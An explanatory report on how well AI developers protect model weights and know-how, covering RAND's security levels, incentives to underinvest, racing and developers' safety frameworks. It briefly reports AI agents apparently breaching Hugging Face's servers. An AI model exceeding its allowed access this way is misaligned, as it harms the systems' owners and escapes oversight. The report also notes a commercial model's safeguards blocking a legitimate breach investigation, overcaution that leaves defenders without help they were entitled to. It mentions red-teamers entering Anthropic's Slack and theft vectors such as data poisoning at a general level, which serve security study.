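# Competition and unequal model security among AI developers in the United States, Europe and China

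## What model security protects and how it is graded

Model security is the protection of an AI model, and the know-how used to build it, against theft, leaks and unauthorised copying. It concerns governments as well as companies because the most capable models may matter for national security, and the developers in the United States, Europe and China that train them do not all protect them equally well.

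Model security protects model weights and algorithmic insights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models, and they exist in code, documents and people's heads.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Others keep them private (closed weights), so customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back without receiving the model itself. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A company that publishes its finished models may still have other things to guard, such as unreleased models and its training methods.

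Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They govern what a user can get out of a model, while model security governs who holds a copy. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, was investigating a break-in on its own servers and asked a commercial frontier model to analyse the attacker's activity log. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the model's safeguards blocked the queries because the model could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on its own machines. The blocked queries show that the commercial model had strict safeguards, but not how well its developer protects the weights.

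A failure of security can undo a model's safeguards, but a user who gets past the safeguards with prompts does not obtain the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that governments commissioned, warns that anyone who steals closed weights could remove the safeguards from them and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a legitimate developer.

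### A file that works at once, and know-how that travels

A stolen weight file is useful immediately because the developer has already paid for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief still needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training begins. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

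The large size of the weights file helps the defender. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and creates noticeable network traffic. If a developer stores a one-terabyte file behind hardware that lets out no more than one megabyte per second, copying the whole file takes more than eleven days, and the security team has that long to notice. Most staff who use a model do not need to read the raw file, so a developer can give them an interface that answers questions but resists copying.

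Know-how offers no such advantage. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe insights that can be conveyed in a few sentences of conversation. Experts at their workshop said that even an insight as consequential as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Engineers, researchers and executives all need some of this knowledge to do their jobs. When one of them moves to a competitor, the knowledge moves too, and network monitoring will not detect it.

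Whether know-how is worth as much as the weights depends on the thief. Stolen weights give an immediate capability, but only that of one model. Using a stolen insight requires a new training run, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so an amateur can do little with it except sell it. For a well-resourced company or state, it can be worth more than any single model because it carries over to every later generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every large language model they trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level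 of language-model performance about every eight months. Such savings give a rival short of chips a reason to steal algorithmic improvements.

Stealing a model's weights can also expose some of the developer's insights, because the weights reveal part of how the developer built the model. Protecting know-how while leaving the weights exposed would therefore make little sense.

### The five security levels

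RAND grades protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. They initially assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level at which the matching attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the assignments in further rounds with the experts.

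| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Typical measures for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted hacking | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs; best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; mandatory outside security reviews |
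| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | Copy-resistant interfaces; sign-off by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use; isolated storage |
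| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2, a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3, tenfold from SL3 to SL4, and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, so "one level better" means quite different things at different points on the scale.

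The kind of work required also changes at higher levels. SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the defender must also protect against insiders and assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. At SL4 the defender stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

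A developer cannot make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. Excellent network defences will not stop a bribed engineer or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND expects organisations to have a significantly harder time securing their weights if the intelligence services of the country they operate in use state power against them.

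RAND's own account gives little reason to rely on SL5, the top level of its scale. RAND defines it cautiously, requiring only a credible case that the system would stop most of the attacks to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", partly because nobody had yet developed the equipment for serving a model to customers under those conditions. RAND also expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach that level.

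Its experts disagreed in interviews about whether the level would work even if somebody built it. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about the cap on outgoing data, which critics thought ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate use.

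This pattern is unsurprising, because states hide their best operations and few experts have seen one. SL1 to SL3 are based on a fair amount of shared experience, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. A policy that requires SL5 would mandate measures whose effect experts dispute.

### Grading the protection of know-how

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker and defined a parallel set of insight security levels, which add measures to those for weights. A developer may aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

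The researchers list 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the 2024 list. The six new ones are mostly old-fashioned methods: former employees, coaxing information out of staff, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away. The 20 experts they consulted ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people, as the most serious category. The experts also judged several routes feasible for even the weakest attackers, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These routes take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

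The main principle of defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how into compartments and giving each person access to as few as possible. At level 2, developers informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and they have proper procedures for when staff leave. Level 3 makes the compartments formal, with access lists, sensitivity labels on documents, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee should be able to reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

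Security starts to interfere with research at level 4, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas and compartments prevent this. Level 4 also restricts international travel, requires staff to report certain relationships, subjects publications and social media to company review, and allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. Level 5 forbids remote work on insights entirely and includes living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that levels 4 and 5 would reshape how an organisation operates, and that some of the measures might not be feasible without government assistance. Level 5, for example, calls for security-cleared staff and for hardened facilities that may need government coordination and take years to complete.

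The experts again disagreed about the upper levels, partly along professional lines. Several from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought these measures essential against a state. The experts generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and very expensive, whichever point they stressed. They disagreed about whether a given company's know-how justified the disruption.

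### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. The two statements are consistent if "theft" means an outsider taking the file and "leak" includes a copy passed on by someone with legitimate access. The developer cannot get the file back in either case.

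On the evidence public by October 2026, the statement still appears to hold, though two intrusions that year raised related concerns. In July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, reached internal datasets and harvested credentials. The Indian Express reported that the company had found no tampering with public models and was still investigating whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data. OpenAI said in an August technical report on the incident that the attackers were probably its own AI agents. Most of the models Hugging Face hosts are open-weight, so nobody needs to steal them.

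The other case involved a closed developer. In October the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had got into the Slack workspace of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, through flaws in third-party software. A chat application normally holds conversations between colleagues rather than weights, so this kind of access is more likely to expose insights than weights. thezvi adds that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack, so a flaw at one supplier could expose two competing developers.

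The clean public record offers little reassurance. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. People would probably know if a thief had posted a stolen frontier model online, but an intelligence service could have copied one without the public finding out. Theft of insights is even harder to identify, because a rival that suddenly adopts a technique may have stolen it, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out independently.

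### Two different shortfalls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that it varies between developers. Some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly the SL3 attackers, while others have made no public commitment.

The first observation compares a developer with its likely attackers, and the second compares developers with each other. Here, "security gap" means only the difference in protection between developers that hold models of similar capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase more loosely, for both kinds of shortfall. The definition is limited to models of similar capability because a poorly protected model that is years behind the frontier may be a problem for its owner, but a thief could not use it as a substitute for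 the best model.

A hypothetical example shows how the two measures can change differently. Developers A and B hold equally capable models. A protects its model at SL3 and B at SL1, but the likely attacker is a state running a standard operation, which requires SL4 protection. A is one level short, B is three levels short, and the security gap between them is two levels. If both improve by one level, A becomes adequately protected and B becomes less exposed, but the gap stays at two. If only A improves by one level, A becomes adequately protected but the gap grows to three, and the attacker can still get an equally capable model from B.

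Either shortfall is hard to measure from outside. RAND offers its levels as benchmarks rather than as a compliance standard, and describes judging which real systems meet them as "a challenging and even controversial task". Developers also have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, so outsiders mostly have to compare what companies have promised. Those promises may not match actual security, since a company can promise SL3 without having reached it, or exceed SL2 without having promised anything.

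## How competition changes the incentive to pay for security

Protecting a model always takes money and, more importantly, time, while the theft it guards against may never happen. Engineers who could be working on the next model rebuild servers instead, and researchers wait for approvals that they did not need before. These measures make theft less likely, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, and the developer has no commercial reason to count that harm when deciding how much security to put in place.

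### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a security programme would delay a developer's next model by a month, costing it $2 billion in lost business, and would cut the risk of theft over the coming year from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the developer $8 billion, the 15-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $1.2 billion to it. This is less than the programme would cost, so the developer refuses it.

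If a theft would also do $30 billion of harm to others, such as the victims of cyberattacks that criminals run with the stolen model, the programme's total benefit is 15% of $38 billion, or $5.7 billion. That is nearly three times its $2 billion cost. Economists call harm that the decision-maker does not bear an externality. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this one, but outside harm of about $5.3 billion would be enough to justify the programme.

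Changing one input at a time gives different decisions:

| Case | Cost to the developer | Benefit to the developer | Benefit including others | Does the developer accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2bn | $1.2bn | $5.7bn | No |
| A rival accepts the same delay | $0.5bn | $1.2bn | $5.7bn | Yes |
| A larger lead raises the developer's loss from theft to $16bn | $2bn | $2.4bn | $6.9bn | Yes |

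When the rival waits too, the developer loses only the income that both companies postpone. It no longer loses the other $1.5 billion, which would have gone to the rival. The developer changes its mind even though the thieves are no less capable and the programme works no better. The economy as a whole would not have lost that $1.5 billion, since customers would have bought a similar service elsewhere. The developer's own accounts therefore overstate what security costs society and understate what it is worth.

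The example covers only one year of protection. If the protection lasted two years and the loss from theft stayed the same, the private benefit would roughly double and the programme would pay for itself. A developer can count on the second year more when protecting algorithmic insights than when protecting weights, because weights lose their value sooner. Measures that protect every future model, such as better-designed data centres, are therefore easier to justify commercially than measures tied to one release.

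### Why developers spend too little

A month's delay costs a lab more when being first matters more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor, which compounds to 2.5 over a year. If two labs are evenly matched, a one-month delay lowers a lab's chance of winning from 50% to about 48.1%. With a prize of $80 billion, the lab's expected loss is about $1.5 billion, the same loss that disappeared in the example when the rival waited.

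Gan also derives how much danger a month's delay must remove before a racing lab accepts it. This threshold is *Nr + κ(N − 1)π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, *κ* is how much arriving a month earlier raises the chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the labs coordinated, it would be 0.25%. About 7.5 percentage points of the difference come from the contest for the prize, and the other half a point comes from each lab ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the others.

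That split is less informative than it looks, because Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. That choice largely determines how much is attributed to the contest. The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control over AI rather than a theft. But a month lost to a security programme still puts a lab behind, just as any other lost month would, and much of that disadvantage disappears if all labs lose the month together.

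The largest American developers seem to be shorter of time than of money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on what these companies should do about their internal models, notes that a funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. It still finds that companies have strong incentives to do little more than they do now, and it warns that proposals which ignore the effect on employees' working lives will lead to more inertia. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that isolated networks slow research and may put off recruits used to Silicon Valley's open culture. It also considers SL5, the top security level, too expensive for any single company.

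Developers that are behind may be especially reluctant to slow down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could develop safely or take a faster, better-paid and riskier course. Those who were behind chose the risky course more often than those who were ahead, and participants chose it frequently even at the highest level of personal risk. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company with a board, lawyers and a security department, but it suggests that making developers bear more of the losses from a theft would not entirely stop them from neglecting security to move faster.

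Free-riding lowers security spending further. Many developers rely on the same open-source software, and a repair to a shared library protects all of them, whoever pays for it. Suppose a repair costs $50 million and is worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. According to AI Frontiers, developers will be more tempted to leave such work to others as competition intensifies.

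The harm to outsiders would remain even if a developer had no competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety measures when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Harms from stolen model weights fit this description. A criminal who used a stolen model to break into a hospital's systems would be unlikely to reveal which model it was, and the hospital would have little chance of recovering its losses from the developer.

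A board may count some of this harm anyway. In the example, a board that weighted each dollar of harm to others at just 18 cents would approve the programme. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that some frontier developers are public benefit corporations, a legal form that gives directors legal cover to consider people affected by the company's activities. The essay adds that a stock-market listing could put this under pressure. The legal form permits security spending that benefits others but does not require any particular amount.

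### Why developers spend anything at all

Developers have the best commercial reason to pay for security when they have a lead worth protecting. AI Frontiers describes how developers hold back models that can speed up their own research, because selling access would give competitors the same help. They also have good reason to guard these models closely, and the third row of the table shows the effect of this incentive.

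By the same reasoning, a developer in a crowded field has less to gain from protecting its model. If several rivals already have models about as good, a thief who sells access to a stolen copy takes few additional customers from its owner. Close competition can therefore raise the cost of a delay while reducing the value to the developer of what the delay protects. Criminals may still be able to do just as much harm with the model.

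Private firms can keep secrets when their own money depends on it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the example of quantitative trading firms. People at such firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their edge. The comparison suggests that AI developers could protect themselves much better against ordinary industrial espionage with existing technology. It is less useful for state espionage. The incentives also differ, because a trading firm bears most of the loss when its strategy leaks, while an AI developer does not bear most of the loss from a leak.

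Customers' trust and government contracts could also raise spending on security. Suppose a government offered a contract worth $1 billion in profit only to developers that adopted the programme. The private benefit would rise from $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion, just enough to cover the cost. A contract that required only general assurances would not have this effect, because the developer could win it without the programme.

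The need to keep customers' trust is probably a weaker incentive. Business customers care most about their own data, and a developer can protect that data well while protecting its weights badly. Customers also cannot react to a theft that nobody has noticed. AI Frontiers expects a breach, a regulatory shock or a damaged reputation to make companies invest, but warns that they might then start too late, because security has to cover every hardware component and software supplier and takes a long time to build. A developer that waits until protecting its model is worth $16 billion may therefore be unable to secure it in time.

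### When the rivals are states

Rivalry between states adds attackers with larger budgets and different aims. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk discovery and a lawsuit, but an intelligence service could use the model in secret. AI Frontiers describes theft as a possible shortcut for China or Russia, since training a frontier model costs close to $1 billion and requires chips that American export controls are meant to keep from them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of role-playing games about AI races, lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games. This is evidence of what players expect states to do, but it doesn't show how often a real operation would succeed.

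An additional attacker can reduce a developer's incentive to pay for security. If the earlier example also includes a 30% chance that a foreign state steals the model whatever the developer does, the programme reduces the chance of at least one theft from 44% to 33.5%. Assuming a second theft would add nothing to the developer's loss, the programme's private benefit falls from $1.2 billion to $840 million. A developer that regards state theft as unavoidable may therefore spend less on stopping criminals, even though criminals could do harm that the state would not.

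Attackers also adjust to what the defender does, which the fixed 20% and 5% leave out. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models software security in general. The defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker observes it before deciding how hard to search for flaws. An attack that is technically possible may then not be worth attempting, so good security can protect more than the individual measures suggest. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of cyber defence with AI on both sides, the attacker instead gains more from investing in its own AI as the defender deploys more, because there is more defence to wear down. Neither model deals specifically with weight theft, where deterrence should work less well because developers keep their defences private and a state may want the weights badly enough to try anyway.

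States also have an interest in keeping models secret. A government that expects AI to determine military strength will see a rival's gain as a national loss, even if the company that trained the model loses few customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists protecting weights and algorithmic secrets among the things the United States would need to do to stay ahead, but calls a race for unilateral advantage highly dangerous. Someone who opposes such a race can therefore still support stronger security at American developers.

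Aschenbrenner writes that security measures that slowed research by 10% might hurt a single lab in competition with others, but the country would be better off if every lab accepted them, because keeping 90% of the pace as a national advantage is better than keeping none. This is the logic of the second row of the table. He assumes, however, that foreign rivals would otherwise steal everything at once and could use all of it, when they would also need chips and skilled staff. A rule for American labs would also leave Chinese labs free to keep their pace. The cost would fall all the way to $0.5 billion only if every close competitor waited, or if the foreign ones were too far behind to take the business.

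He also argues that companies could not stop a determined state even if they all paid for security. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. Governments can vet staff more intensively than companies and threaten leakers with prison, and their agencies know more about state attackers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that could slow them, especially if they think other countries are not taking comparable steps. A government that wants speed as well as secrecy could therefore be as reluctant as a company to impose a month's delay.

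### Does better security make racing more attractive?

Some people worry that good security would make the race worse. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it was trained, training one would bring little profit or military advantage, and few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work, could dominate the rest. Better security therefore makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which gives competitors more reason to hurry.

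Gan's model of racing labs gives this some formal support. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, three labs put 50% of their computing power into research and get through the period in 18 months. If arriving early counts for twice as much, they put in 95% and take 14.6 months. If it counts for half as much, they put in 8% and take 29.4 months. When every lab publishes all its findings at once, none can get ahead, and they take 69 months, as they would have chosen to do together. If theft makes being first less valuable, preventing theft should speed the labs up.

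But theft spreads findings less effectively than publication does. A spy passes them to one rival, perhaps months late, and no one else learns them. Gan notes that even a short delay in publishing would restore some of the competition, and leaves foreign rivals out of the model. The labs in the model slow down only because they fear the consequences of their own speed. The baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a scenario that Gan treats as the upper end of a range. Labs that thought the danger was small would have far less reason to slow down, whether or not anyone was stealing from them.

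*Hot Take* also points to evidence against the claim that fear of theft holds back investment. It says states could almost certainly steal from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI. A likely explanation is that a foreign intelligence service cannot openly sell a stolen model to OpenAI's customers, so state theft costs investors little. The claim is therefore more plausible for governments that want a military advantage than for companies that want revenue.

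For governments, the main reply is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months means a breakneck race with no room for caution. On this view, theft creates the dangerous race by letting the second country catch up with the first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after *ln(1 + δG/a)/δ* months, where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the follower's own speed and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months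 to catch up, which in this simple version means that diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress at the start. With half as much diffusion, catching up would take about 16 months, and with none it would take more than 29. Better security could remove only part of this diffusion, which includes published papers and staff who change jobs, but any reduction would give the leader more time to stop safely.

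A leader might use that time to go faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how quickly to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting restraint between firms that start even is not. When the risk is high enough, in one equilibrium the leader runs ahead to a chosen distance and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore works only for a leader that takes the danger seriously, since any other leader would just have a longer lead.

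In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) share the premise of *Hot Take* that companies cannot currently prevent theft by states, but they use it to argue against racing. They reason that a country that reaches AGI first may not stay far enough ahead to dominate the others, so racing makes less sense. Better security would weaken this argument but would not defeat their whole case, since they also expect a losing country to consider sabotage or even military strikes on data centres. Preventing theft might make those options more tempting to a government that fears domination, which is a reason to pair better security with credible reassurance.

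Misuse is the plainest reason to improve security anyway. *Hot Take* concedes that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse, because stolen weights can reach criminals who were never in the race. On balance, the racing argument identifies a real downside, mostly in competition between states, but it does not justify leaving models easy to steal. Nobody has measured how developers or governments change their pace when security improves, so the size of that downside is a guess.

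### When secrecy hides how far a rival has got

Security can also hide how advanced a developer is, and models of AI races differ on whether that helps. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends on how many precautions the winner took. These precautions are against accidents rather than theft, but the model shows what happens when teams can or cannot see each other's skill.

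With two teams, the formulas imply that secrecy can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. If skill and precautions matter about equally, and each team minds a rival's success half as much as a disaster, the risk is 42% when each team knows both teams' skill and 56% when it knows only its own. If skill matters twice as much, and each team thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk is again 42% with open information but 33% with secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that more information can be dangerous, since a leader that sees a rival close behind will take fewer precautions. They also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

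Fudenberg and Koh find a clearer drawback of secrecy when firms can respond to each other over time. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it releases a model can break an understanding to go slowly and build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay before release allows a larger lead and makes restraint harder to sustain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that secrecy meant to stop competitors from copying ideas also denies the public the information it needs to hold developers to account.

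Much of this conflict is avoidable for model weights, because a developer can tell a government or a rival what its best internal model can do, and let outsiders test it, without giving anyone a copy. AI Frontiers recommends roughly this combination, with more disclosure to the government about internal models and stronger protection of the models themselves. The conflict is harder to avoid for algorithmic insights, because inspectors who want to know how fast a lab is advancing may need to see the research itself. In an agreement between rival countries, some of those inspectors would work for the other side. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's explanation that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's own calculation leaves out that danger and counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

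## What American and European developers promise, and how rivalry has changed it

Developers make most of their security promises in safety frameworks, published policies that set out which protections they will apply at which level of model capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and notes that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. These revisions are some of the best public evidence on rivalry, because they show which promises a developer dropped and the reasons it gave.

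### Three sets of promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires extra protection when a model reaches the High level in any of them, and more at the Critical level. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, matches capabilities to RAND's security levels.

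The table compares these three developers. It is no guide to Meta, xAI or Mistral, whose promises may be stronger or weaker.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker it aims to stop | "Most attackers", with no assured level of protection | Not specified | Depends on the capability: the attackers matched to SL2 at the low end, SL4 at the high end |
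| Capability that triggers protection | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | High or Critical capability in a tracked category | Several "critical capability levels"; about SL4 once AI research hardly needs people |
| Exceptions | State programmes that target the company; insiders who can get access to systems that process weights | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards, on conditions | The levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on other developers |
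| Outside check | Yearly review of procedure; review of risk reports in some cases | Independent audits, with public summaries | None specified |

Anthropic's promise for its own models is weaker than its advice to the industry. The company maintains a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in anticipation of capabilities that its earlier models did not have (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals, Anthropic (2026) hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

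For two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly SL4, the level meant to stop a leading state's standard operations. One is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 itself in either case. When its models can automate research, it plans to have finished some research projects on extreme security, to log and analyse all its critical development work, and to publish reports on its progress.

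Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the main hardening goal in its roadmap, to achieve most of a list of security improvements, is due on 1 July 2027. The capability could therefore arrive some months before the improvements meant to protect it.

The roadmap's history also shows how hard the upper levels are to reach. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to build a small mock research environment with isolated networks and strong physical security, and to measure how much this would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and moved the resources to general hardening, which it said would bring larger safety benefits. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thinks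 powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put other work ahead of physical security. The May delay is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry because Anthropic was choosing between two security projects, although a company under less time pressure might have funded both.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the actual security of frontier companies at about SL3, which is one author's estimate and not an audit result. The essay does credit Anthropic with an SL4 measure that allows only approved software to run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for a hardware limit.

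OpenAI's security standard for High capability lists sensible practices but doesn't specify a class of attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that nobody can derive a level of security from such principles and that the standard lacks accountability. OpenAI also put off defining its security standard for Critical capability. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in one of its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate governance framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules. That document also covers security but leaves the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

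Google DeepMind has the clearest benchmark of the three for outsiders, because anyone can look up what SL3 or SL4 involves. But it is also the least committed to its benchmark, since it calls the levels recommendations.

### What a rating of documents can measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is an independent assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

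The 54% figure is some evidence against the argument that competition makes better promises impossible, because each commitment behind it has already been made by at least one company facing competitors of its own. This doesn't prove that one company could make all of them together, but the typical framework falls well short of the commitments that individual companies have shown to be possible.

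The scores cover risk management in general. Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", together with safeguards against misuse. The median score in this category was 21%, and a company that combined the best existing practices would score 54%. A company could do well in this category with detailed safeguards and thin security commitments. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34% applies to the earlier version.

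Stelling and colleagues rated whether a company had written a commitment down, not how good the commitment was. They acknowledge this limit, and also that documents may not match practice and that scoring involves judgement. A company with a detailed policy and poor defences would therefore outscore one with a one-page policy and excellent defences.

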